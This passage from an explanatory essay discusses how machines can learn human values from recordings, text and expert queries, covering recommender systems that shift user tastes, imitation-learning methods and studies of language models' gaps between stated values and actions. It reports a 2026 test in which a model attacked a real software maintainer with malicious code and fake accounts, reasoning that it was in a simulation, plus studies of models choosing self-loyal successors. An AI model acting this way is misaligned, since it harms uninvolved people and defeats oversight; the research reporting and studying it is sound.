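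Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied this with recommenders, the programs that choose which videos or posts to show people. They simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever they expected to be easy to satisfy. Some tastes also made users more predictable, so a recommender could please them more reliably. One recommender maximised immediate satisfaction, and another maximised the total over the whole run. The researchers scored the results by the users' tastes at each moment, by their tastes at the start, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random:

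| Recommender | By tastes at the time | By tastes at the start | By tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender did best by the first measure because it pushed users towards the predictable tastes. Its choices scored slightly below zero when judged by the tastes users started with. The recommender trained on all three scores produced somewhat less immediate satisfaction but left users' tastes much closer to what they would otherwise have been.

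A model trained only on a passive record of recommendations and choices learned to predict how users' tastes would drift under a recommender that wasn't in the data. A recommender trained entirely inside that model, on the same three scores, did nearly as well as one trained on the simulated users themselves. However, the researchers had to tell the model how users choose, given their tastes. They also designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and real users are more complicated than simulated ones.

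But predicting a change in someone's tastes doesn't show whether the change is good. The researchers chose the three scores themselves and call them preliminary. They don't want a system that tries to stop everyone's tastes from changing. Random recommendations are also only a rough stand-in for life without a recommender.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's successive reward functions a machine should serve. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he rates this at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and believers rate it at +100. If each showing is scored by Bob's rating at the time, three showings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises this total will convert him. The same three showings total −300 by his original reward function and +300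 by the believer's.

If the system goes by Bob's original wishes and he is already a believer when it starts, it will try to keep him one, and to win him back if he begins to have doubts. Following people's original wishes can also make them miserable. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A machine that served his first ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

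Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each either allows influence that people would object to or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious rule accepts a policy only if every version of the person prefers it to the machine doing nothing, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing. Making the machine short-sighted doesn't solve the problem either, because a short-sighted recommender is rewarded for showing clickbait, which gets attention now but reduces trust later.

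Even a complete list of what someone would want before and after a change may not settle whether the change was legitimate. Bob's numbers would equally well describe someone who hates their first piano lesson and loves all the later ones, and most people would be happy to see that person taught. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by retelling their example so that the influence seems welcome, without changing the mathematics.

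Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose wishes count when wishes change. Records of people's behavior contain traces of how they do this. For example, people thank some of those who changed their minds, such as teachers, and resent others, such as pushy salesmen. A learner could infer a good deal from this about which kinds of influence people accept from each other. But it would have to guess which kinds they would accept from a machine that talks to them every day for years. If it waited to see whether they approved, it would already have changed the people whose approval it was checking.

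Suppose Ana's machine could keep a cactus healthy more easily than her basil. Over a year, it remarks now and then on how little water a cactus needs, until she gives the basil away and buys one. She is happy with it, so by her present tastes the machine has done well. When she was filmed, though, she wanted basil and had never considered a cactus. She might have been grateful then for the suggestion, or furious about a year of hints. The film can't show which, because it ends before the machine's first remark.

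## What do language models show about going from text to action?

The films of Ana's kitchen show what she did, but not why she did it or how she felt afterwards. Writing often records all three, because people explain their decisions and express regret about things they did years ago. Language models learn from enormous collections of such text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of their training, they learn to predict the next word of existing documents. They don't act or ask questions during this stage, so pretraining is a case of learning about people by passive observation, and by far the largest one.

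Many language models now work as agents that run programs, visit websites and spend hours on tasks. A released model's conduct can't show by itself whether values learned from text hold up in action, because developers also train models on judgements of their answers, and often on whether they complete tasks. Some experiments give better evidence because the researchers controlled what went into the training.

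### How a passive learner can learn to experiment

The most hopeful evidence comes from an experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, in which a cloned agent found and used a causal link that was absent from all its training records. Those records covered 1,277 patterns of influence among the five variables, A to E. D never affected E in any of them, even indirectly, although a common cause sometimes made the two rise and fall together.

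After the agent had set each variable once, to 4 or −4, a cue indicated which one to raise, which in the test was E. A grasp of the new link explains the agent's success better than simple rules do. One such rule is to repeat the experiment that gave the highest E. But if setting D to 4 greatly lowered E, the best action may be to set D to −4, which the agent hasn't tried. The agent's choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched this rule or rules based on correlations.

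The agent scored much lower when it could only watch each system run on its own, in both training and the test, instead of running experiments itself. It also needed variety in the records. When they covered 428 patterns of influence instead of 1,277, it handled the new link less well, and with 195 it did badly.

So an agent can learn from records how to find out what its actions cause. This agent didn't learn what to aim for, because the cue told it which variable to raise. It would have raised E just as efficiently if a high E hurt somebody. None of the recorded experiments did harm, so the records couldn't teach it that some experiments are unacceptable. Ana's machine, for example, could pour 500 ml of water into the basil's pot to find out what happens, even if that would harm the plant.

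### What explanations add

In a harder game from the same work, an agent earns a reward for picking the object that is unique in one particular feature, which may be colour, shape or texture. The rewarded feature changes from game to game, and the agent has to discover it by altering objects and seeing which choices are rewarded. Agents learned this much better when they were also trained to predict a sentence explaining each result, for example that the rewarded feature was shape.

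Explanations also taught agents which rule to follow when the expert's behaviour fitted several. In another set of records, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so any of the three could explain the expert's choices. Each group of agents learned to predict explanations that mentioned only one of these features. When different objects were later unique in different features, each group chose by the feature in its explanations. A driver's remark that she braked for a pedestrian could help a clone in the same way, since the recording alone may not show whether she was responding to the pedestrian or to the brake light on the dashboard.

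However, the recorded choices were the same for every group, so they couldn't have corrected a misleading explanation. The explanations in the game came from a program and were reliable, while people's explanations of their own behaviour often aren't.

Lampinen and colleagues tested learning from text alone using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model that had not been trained with feedback. They described the game in words and showed the model four worked examples, in which the right feature was always one of two, such as colour or shape. Chinchilla then had to play a game in which the right feature was the third, such as texture. It usually succeeded if the examples included explanations and step-by-step reasoning, but not if they contained only the moves and results. It did much worse on texture when the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer,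 because none of those examples showed the expert trying texture.

Text is full of people trying things and explaining what happened, as in scientific papers and accounts of fixing a program. Pretraining on text can therefore teach a model more about causes than a silent film could. Lampinen and colleagues still expect models that also train on their own actions to be more reliable, partly because this training corrects mistakes that no expert would make.

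### From predicting people to serving them

A model that predicts text well has to predict what people praise, resent and fight over. Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, argues that such a system may therefore model human values in a form that developers could use. But a system can predict behavior accurately without representing values in a usable form. A simulation of every molecule in Ana's body, for example, would predict everything she does, but nobody could find her wish for healthy basil among the molecules.

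Real networks can't track every molecule, so they need summaries. Wentworth points out that networks trained only to predict often represent "tree" with a single neuron or a simple combination of a few. This is probably because the concept keeps what matters about a tree from a distance and leaves out details such as the exact pattern of its bark. Wentworth gave a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would represent human values about as simply as networks represent trees.

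A system can contain such a model of values without being guided by it. For example, it could predict how Ana would react to a dead plant but do nothing to keep the plant alive. Wentworth makes this objection too, and suggests that feedback training might, by luck, connect the model to the system's actions. People's judgements are only a stand-in for what they value, but if a network already represents their values, using that representation may be the easiest way to predict the judgements.

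This works only if the judgements are good enough to point to human values but too rough to reveal how the judgements differ from those values. Suppose the judges like long answers, and this changes their verdict in 2 of every 100 comparisons. Among 50 comparisons, there will be about one such case, which could easily be a slip. Among a million, there will be about 20,000, and a model that has learned the judges' taste for length will predict their verdicts better than one that relies on what readers value. Adding more comparisons of the same kind can therefore lead a model further from human values.

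Wentworth wasn't sure any data would meet both conditions, and gave this second step a 10 to 20 per cent chance of working even if the first succeeded, or about 10 per cent for the whole path. Wentworth expected failure to produce a system that only looks as if it does what people want, because people keep the systems that look that way. These numbers are one writer's guesses, but researchers can compare what a model says with what it does to test whether the first step can succeed while the second fails.

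### What models say and what they choose

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, made such a comparison for 56 values, such as equality and social power, in 132 scenarios that each paired one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics. They asked each model how much it agreed with a value in each scenario, then separately had it choose between two written actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. For example, one action expressing social power is to choose the family's health care provider and make sure that everyone complies. When asked about health in Nigeria, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with social power as a value but chose the action that expressed it.

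The F1 score for agreement between the models' statements and choices, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.179 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini. F1 can be low even when most answers match, and GPT-4o-mini's statements conflicted with its choices in 1,144 of 7,392 cases, or about 15 per cent. The test itself may have caused some of those conflicts. A language model wrote the actions, and annotators judged that only 88 per cent of a sample expressed the intended value.

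These "actions" are also only text. Choosing a sentence about a health care provider has no consequences, so the study compares two kinds of answer more than it compares words with deeds. We would also expect a good predictor of people to be somewhat inconsistent, since, as Shen and colleagues note, psychologists have long documented a gap between the values people state and how they behave.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked at real moves, though in a very small world. The model gpt-oss-20b had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a grid. For 3,194 decisions, the researchers estimated from the network's internal activity where the model represented itself as being. They inferred how much it valued each position from its moves, by inverse reinforcement learning. They then defined

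gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move,

with both averages taken over the estimated positions. Suppose the estimate gives an 80 per cent chance that the key is to the left and a 20 per cent chance that it is above, and reaching it is worth 1 point. Moving left is worth 0.8 and moving up 0.2, so a model that moves up has a gap of 0.6.

The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. After reasoning, the model's position was harder to read from its internal activity, so the improvement didn't come from a clearer picture of the situation. In three examples from the study, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and moved into it anyway.

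The size of the gap is uncertain because the inferred values predicted only 45 per cent of new moves after reasoning and 29 per cent before it, while guessing among the four directions would get 25 per cent right. The researchers' other experiments are more convincing. When they swapped in the reasoning from a different decision, the model's move followed the new reasoning. Editing the model's internal activity changed the move much less reliably. A network can therefore contain information that an observer can read but that has little control over what the network does. Wentworth's objection is that this may be true of values.

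### An attack that the model called harmful

The most serious example comes from a July 2026 test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attack did no harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

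In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the moment before the model submitted the code. They gave the model a summary of its work and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. In some runs, the model then continued the task with a simulator in place of the internet. In others, the researchers asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

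After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When it continued the task, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models tested also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that doing so would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, because the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

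One possible explanation is that the model doubted the setting was real. In the original run, it called the people it was attacking "personas" in the exercise. If it had good reason to think so, the attack would be weaker evidence of how it treats people. But its reasons were poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants have these files too. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas careless reasoning should sometimes err the other way. They call this a form of motivated reasoning. Anthropic found something similar in a separate incident. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation,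 despite clear evidence that it wasn't.

Doubt about the setting also makes the follow-up experiments harder to interpret, though these really were simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 other invented security tasks and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7, and the other four in 1 per cent or fewer. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of its runs that its results were fabricated, so its figure may not show what it would do on the real internet. Even so, its attacks broke the rules of the task.

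Later training may also be responsible. A model rewarded for finishing tasks could learn to find reasons to bypass whatever stops it from finishing. The direction of Mythos 5's errors fits this, and lack of ability doesn't explain them, because less capable Anthropic models gave fewer invalid reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues favour this explanation, but they had no detailed information about the training and call their evidence indirect.

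They also raise the possibility of a failure of transfer, in which training a model to avoid harm works well for direct questions but less well many steps into a difficult task. This would be a distribution shift like the one that affects cloned drivers. Rewards for finishing could also contribute, since a strong pull towards completing the task would matter most in long tasks. Neither explanation attributes the problem to the pretraining text. The model's answers to direct questions suggest that it could apply the ordinary standard against harming strangers, whatever stage of training that standard came from, but that the standard didn't guide what it did during the task.

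Newer Anthropic models attacked far less often, but they also suspected much more often that they were being tested, whereas Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement would remain if the newer models didn't suspect a test, so it is unclear whether better training has largely solved the problem.

Security tasks, which involve attacking things by design, may also elicit these models' worst behavior. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed case of sabotage when four leading models acted instead as coding assistants on safety research.

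### When the text is about AI

To find out what pretraining text contributes, researchers have to vary the text and keep the later training the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) with four language models of 6.9 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most of the material about AI removed. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, which showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well in them for the other.

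They then told each model that it was an AI and gave it situations with two possible actions, such as building a successor that is loyal to its developers or one that is secretly loyal to itself. The figures show how often the models chose the bad action before any later training:

| Pretraining text | Situations that the invented documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
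| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AIs behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AIs behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The first column of results partly tests memory, because the researchers had generated thousands of documents for each situation. The second column is better evidence because it covers situations that the documents didn't. Good examples still had an effect in those situations, but bad examples made no difference.

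All four models then went through the same later training, which included examples of safe answers and comparisons between answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs, so the effect of the text lasted. But the later training dealt mostly with misuse by people, not with deception or power-seeking by AIs, and training aimed at those problems might have narrowed the difference.

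After the later training, the model that had read extra documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the one that had read ordinary text. This result doesn't fit the idea that models only imitate what they read. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to remove later.

The experiment also shows how predicting text can work against the values expressed in it. People who write about a treacherous AI are usually warning against it, so their writing is good evidence that they don't want one. But a network that learns to predict what comes after "the AI decided to" can learn that AIs behave treacherously. When someone later tells the network that it is an AI, what it learned guides its own actions. Records of people watering plants don't have this problem, because the people in them are doing roughly what they want done.

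Tice and colleagues asked models questions that each described a dilemma in a few sentences and offered two written answers. The results don't show whether better pretraining text would also change what a model does many steps into a long task, which is where Mythos 5 went wrong.

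## How much can a few well-chosen questions to people repair?

Suppose Ana's machine finds the basil waterlogged for the first time. Her film doesn't show what to do, and another year of filming might not either, but the machine could ask Ana by phone. If she replied "don't water", that would be enough for that morning. A question put to a person while a system is learning is called an expert query. People have limited time to answer these, so it matters which ones the system asks.

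Some queries require more of people than others. Ana only has to recognise a good result to say which of two pots looks healthier, but she has to know something about plants to say what she would do about a waterlogged pot. If the machine is to watch her care for basil in a pot that drains faster, somebody also has to find such a pot, and Ana has to spend weeks on the demonstration.

A single judgement can be enough when the recordings have already narrowed the possibilities to two. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) train a system on demonstrators whose skill nobody has measured. They assume that each recorded action comes from either a good or a bad way of doing the task, and that the demonstrators mix the two in different proportions. The system can then separate the two kinds of action by predicting which demonstrator each one came from. But it can't tell which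 kind is good, because swapping the labels fits the recordings equally well. One answer from an expert settles this, because the method assumes the answer is right.

### Asking about the machine's own mistakes

Ana's film contains only the mornings that her own care leads to. DAgger, the algorithm from Ross and colleagues, collects her advice on the mornings that the machine's care leads to. The name is short for dataset aggregation, and the steps are these:

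1. Film Ana for a while and train a clone on the film.
2. Let the clone look after the plant, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask Ana what she would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add her answers to the film and train a new clone on everything collected so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the clone that does best in a test.

In step 2 the clone does the watering, whatever Ana answers. If it overwaters, the pot stays wet, and the next question is about a wet pot. In the early rounds Ana can take over some of the time, so that the machine doesn't spend weeks in situations that only a very bad clone would reach.

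The guarantee is that over T mornings the clone has at most uTe more bad mornings than Ana would, where e is its error rate in the situations it reaches itself and u is the most bad mornings that one wrong action can add if Ana takes over straight afterwards. The bound comes from comparing runs in which the clone hands over to Ana one morning later each time. If Ana is in charge from the start, there are no extra bad mornings. Each postponement changes only who acts on one morning, which adds nothing if the clone does what Ana would have done and at most u bad mornings if it doesn't. After T postponements the clone is in charge throughout, and because it errs at rate e, the total added is at most uTe. For 1,000 mornings with e = 0.001 and u = 3, that is 3 bad mornings, whereas the bound for plain cloning, T²e, is all 1,000.

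DAgger tries to find a clone whose e is small. Ross and colleagues proved that it finds one, up to a constant in the total cost, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, provided that some policy the learner can represent fits the expert's answers well. The bound also depends on whether the expert can recover from the clone's mistakes. If one wrong action kills the plant, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for cloning.

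In one test, a human player taught a program to steer a kart in the video game *Super Tux Kart*, on a track that floats in space. More human laps didn't improve a plain clone, because nearly all the laps looked alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the program almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds, and never after 15. But each round was a lap of about 1,000 images, so 15 rounds required about 15,000 answers from the human. The kart also had to go off course to produce the useful questions. The game puts a fallen kart back on the track, but a real car that goes off course could crash.

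### Asking where the candidates disagree

Most of those 15,000 answers probably added little to what the learner could already predict. De Haan and colleagues wanted to ask only questions that would separate the real causes of the expert's actions from misleading cues, such as the dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes.

In one method, a program trains a single network on the demonstrations, switching off a random selection of its inputs at each training step. The trained network can then act as a clone that uses any chosen set of inputs, such as the road without the dashboard. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ such sets, each a different hypothesis about what the expert responds to. The clones then act for a while, and the program ranks the situations they meet by how much the clones disagree. It asks the expert only about the highest-ranked situations. A pedestrian in the road while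 the brake light is off would rank high. Finally, the program tests how well a sample of the clones predicts the expert's answers and uses the results to estimate which inputs matter.

On MountainCar and Hopper, this method found the true causes and scored higher than DAgger with the same number of queries. To reach similar scores, DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. One MountainCar test of this method used 20. The queries still closed only part of the gap between the confused clones and those that had never seen the misleading input.

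On the Atari games, expert queries didn't work. De Haan and colleagues think this is because a clone that agrees with the expert doesn't always score well. In Pong, a clone could agree with the expert on nearly every frame and still miss the ball. Letting the clones play and comparing their final scores did work, but nobody has such a score for how well a machine has served Ana.

The method also needs each input to represent a single variable. When the researchers scrambled MountainCar's three inputs so that each mixed position, speed and previous action, the score after 20 queries fell from −140 to −165. The experts in these tests were also programs, so the answers were free of the errors people make when they get tired or misread a question.

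### What questions save the machine from having to learn

An answer is of little use if the machine can't carry it out. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, give the example of a robot that can bring a peg close to a hole but can't insert it as deftly as a person, because it has no sense of touch. A machine that can't copy the expert in every situation will make some mistakes, and they argue that it has to act to find out which ones are serious.

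Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, ask whether such a machine must be able to represent the expert's whole policy or only her value function, which gives the total score to expect if the machine takes a certain action now and the expert handles everything afterwards. The value function can be much simpler because it leaves out habits that don't affect the score, such as which hand Ana holds the watering can in.

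Suppose a greenhouse has 1,000 plants, each on a trolley with two unmarked buttons. One button sends the plant to the left bench and the other sends it to the right, but which is which varies by trolley. Ana always uses the left bench, where plants thrive without attention. The right bench is just as good if somebody sets its blind correctly. Ana knows whether the blind should be up or down, but the film never shows that bench.

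A machine that uses only Ana's value function rates the two buttons as equally good, so it presses one at random. Half the plants go to the right bench. The machine then has to guess about the blind, with an even chance of being wrong, so on average it loses a quarter of the plants. More film of Ana doesn't help. Viano and colleagues proved that any method can have this problem if it has only recordings and chooses actions purely by their estimated values. In a pair of environments much like this one, every such method loses at least a quarter of a point in at least one of the two, even with unlimited data.

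A clone could press the buttons Ana presses, but only on trolleys it has seen her use. Another theorem shows that, in some families of tasks, any method that learns from recordings alone needs more of them as the number of situations grows, even though the learner has only two candidate value functions to choose between. In the greenhouse, one question about the blind is enough, because the machine can then press either button on any trolley.

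According to the positive theorem, a learner that can question the expert needs only a list of candidate value functions that includes the right one. The algorithm, OVI, works on one step of the task at a time. The learner acts until it reaches that step, then asks what the expert would do there. It finds the candidate that rates the expert's answers furthest above the learner's own choices, and shifts those choices towards the actions that this candidate rates highly. After enough repetitions, no candidate on the list rates the expert much above the learner. Since the right one is on the list, the learner is nearly as good as the expert.

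The number of queries that suffices doesn't depend on the number of situations and grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from a thousand candidates to a million doubles it. Greater accuracy increases it more sharply. Halving the permitted shortfall multiplies the number by 16, or by 4 in a variant that reuses the expert's answers.

In four simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, the expert was a network with 64 units in each layer. Cloning and DAgger worked well when the learner was the same size as the expert and got worse with smaller learners. After ten rounds of questions, OVI still did well when the learner had two units per layer.

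It isn't enough for the learner to have the right reward function. Viano and colleagues describe two-step tasks in which a learner knows the reward function exactly and can both act and question the expert, yet still needs a number of rounds that grows with the number of situations. Knowing that Ana wants healthy plants doesn't tell the machine which button sends a plant where. (A language model writing an answer doesn't have this difficulty, because it knows what each new word does to the text.)

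Recordings can be enough if they thoroughly cover the situations that matter, or if there are enough of them and the learner can represent the expert's policy. But Viano and colleagues don't think good coverage is easy to get in practice.

### Choosing where to watch

The most demanding queries ask a person to show the task under changed conditions, and some conditions reveal much more than others. In the seed shop, Ana's orders hardly show which herb she prefers when the surprise packets are 51 per cent mint. At 90 per cent, they show that she prefers mint but reveal little about how strongly, because she picks the packet almost every time and would do much the same if mint were worth 9 or 11 points to her instead of 10. At 20 per cent, she picks the packet about one time in eight, and that rate depends strongly on how much more she likes mint than chives. Under the usual choice model, one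 order at 20 per cent gives about as much information as 9 orders at 90 per cent, or 500 at 51 per cent. But the best mix depends on her tastes, which the learner is trying to find out.

Villin and colleagues deal with this circularity in two phases. In the warm-up, the learner watches the expert in each available environment in turn, until it has a rough estimate of the reward function. In the second phase, it uses the estimate to calculate which environment would reveal most about the parts of the reward function that are still uncertain and affect which policy is best. It watches the expert there, updates the estimate and chooses again.

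After the warm-up, the largest shortfall in any of the available environments shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. Doubling the number of rounds therefore roughly halves it, whereas a learner whose shortfall shrinks as one over the square root of n needs four times as many rounds to halve it. The number of environments affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate.

In a test with 100 random mazes, choosing where to watch did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. That result comes from a version that skips the warm-up, which the theorem doesn't cover. The version with the warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Choosing helps most when a few environments are much more informative than the rest. It cut the largest shortfall in new environments from 0.196 to 0.126 points with ten unevenly varied environments, but only from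 0.032 to 0.029 with ten evenly varied ones.

All the experts were simulated. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how reliably the expert pursues it. A learner also can't choose an environment that isn't available, such as a kitchen where a machine already does the watering.

### Asking before acting

Someone could ask Ana whether she would mind a machine doing the watering. A question can describe a situation that has never occurred, so they could also ask what she thinks of flooded pots without flooding one.

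Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, automate this with a method called ReQueST. It first learns from recordings how the environment behaves, and then uses that model to invent sequences of behaviour for a person to label step by step as good, neutral or unsafe. It looks for four kinds of behaviour:

- behaviour that several reward models, all trained on the same labels, score very differently;
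- behaviour that the current reward model rates highest, to catch false high scores;
- behaviour that it rates lowest, to check what it has learned about danger;
- behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled so far.

They use the trolley problem to show why ordinary situations aren't enough. If one track is always empty, or staying on course always harms fewer people, then someone who counts lives and someone who refuses to harm one person to save others will make the same choices. Their choices differ when there are people on both tracks and more of them on the current one. That situation is very unlikely to appear in a record of people's behavior, but a program can easily construct it.

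In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a map with a trap in the opposite corner. It started near the goal during training and near the trap when deployed. When people were asked only about real behaviour in training, the methods never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. With questions about invented behaviour, the reward model recognised every unsafe position, and the trained agent never entered the trap.

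Questions about the highest-rated behaviour could have helped with the feeding robot that moved its spoon behind the patient's head. A person could have seen that plan on a screen and rejected it before the robot touched anyone, if the learned model of the environment could depict it. Reddy and colleagues trained their environment model on random actions, which would be dangerous to take with a real car or patient. They suggest using recordings of careful experts and of past accidents instead.

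### Handing over the decision

A machine can also leave a decision to the person while it is working. Cohen and colleagues describe an imitator that does this automatically. It keeps a list of plausible models of the person. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these models assigns, and takes the action with that probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator lets the person decide.

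Suppose there are two plausible models of Ana. On a dry morning, one model gives a 97 per cent chance that she waters the plant and the other gives 95 per cent. The machine has a 95 per cent chance of watering, a 3 per cent chance of leaving the plant alone, and a 2 per cent chance of asking her. On the first waterlogged morning, one model gives a 90 per cent chance that she waters and the other gives zero. The machine never waters on its own that morning, and has a 10 per cent chance of leaving the plant alone and a 90 per cent chance of asking.

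Every answer shifts weight towards the models that predicted it, so the models disagree less. Cohen and colleagues proved that the chance of a query falls towards zero over time. In their toy example, an imitator learns to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million models of the human agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it queried the agent about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4 per cent of the clients' requests, and no client left.

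They guarantee that very unlikely events stay unlikely when the imitator takes over, but only if a correct model of the person is on the initial list, which they admit is often unrealistic. The developers must also set the threshold for "plausible" well below the correct model's starting weight, which they would have to guess. Finally, the world has to respond to an action in the same way whether the person or the imitator takes it, which would be false if a client minded getting advice from a machine.

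Even when all this holds, the theorem's guarantee is extremely weak. Suppose there are two actions, the correct model starts with 1 per cent of the weight, and the threshold is a tenth of that. Over 100 decisions, the bound on the probability of a disaster is below 1 only if the person's own chance of causing it is less than one in a number with more than 100,000 digits. Here the theorem protects only against things the person would practically never do, and the correct model still has up to a 10 per cent chance of dropping off the list. The toy example did far better than the theorem guarantees, but its list contained the correct model.

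### Where asking fails

Asking people only where models disagree won't reveal an error that all the models share. If the kitchen lamp was on every time Ana watered, all the models trained on her film may rely on the lamp. They will then agree even when she leaves the lamp on overnight, so no one is asked. A rule to ask when in doubt would also have done little in the case of Mythos 5, because the model usually treated the maintainer it attacked as simulated and raised few doubts. Reddy and colleagues also ask about unfamiliar behaviour, partly because, they say, a network's estimates of its own uncertainty are inaccurate early in training.

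A machine could also ask at random. But if it asks on one morning in 100 and the error shows on one morning in 1,000, it will ask on a morning when the error shows only about once in 100,000 mornings. Among ten thousand machines that pooled their answers, this would happen about once every ten days.

The person also has to give the right answer. Basil droops when it is too dry and also when its roots are waterlogged. If the machine sends Ana a photograph of a waterlogged plant, she may well tell it to water, although she would have known better if she had felt the soil. Asking again helps only with random slips. If she slips one time in five, the majority of five independent answers is wrong about 6 per cent of the time. But if the photograph misleads her, all five answers will be wrong.

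This is a particular problem for invented situations, since the most informative ones are often the strangest. ReQueST has a setting that makes its questions more realistic but less informative. On the map with the trap, the learner needed unrealistic questions to succeed. In a car-racing game, realistic ones worked best. Reddy and colleagues note that people can find unfamiliar situations hard to interpret and label. They simulated their users, computing the answers from the true reward function, so their experiments don't show how often real people would get such questions wrong. Ana's answer about whether she would mind a machine watering her basil is also partly a guess, because she has never lived with one.

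Asking a question is an action, so it can have unwanted effects. A call at three in the morning about a slightly dry pot would annoy Ana, so the machine needs some information about her wishes before it can ask about the rest. Questions can also change her answers, much as a year of hints about a cactus could. If training rewards the machine for predicting her replies, it may learn to ask leading questions, because they make the replies more predictable. Her answers might be sincere, but the questions would have helped produce the preferences they were meant to measure.
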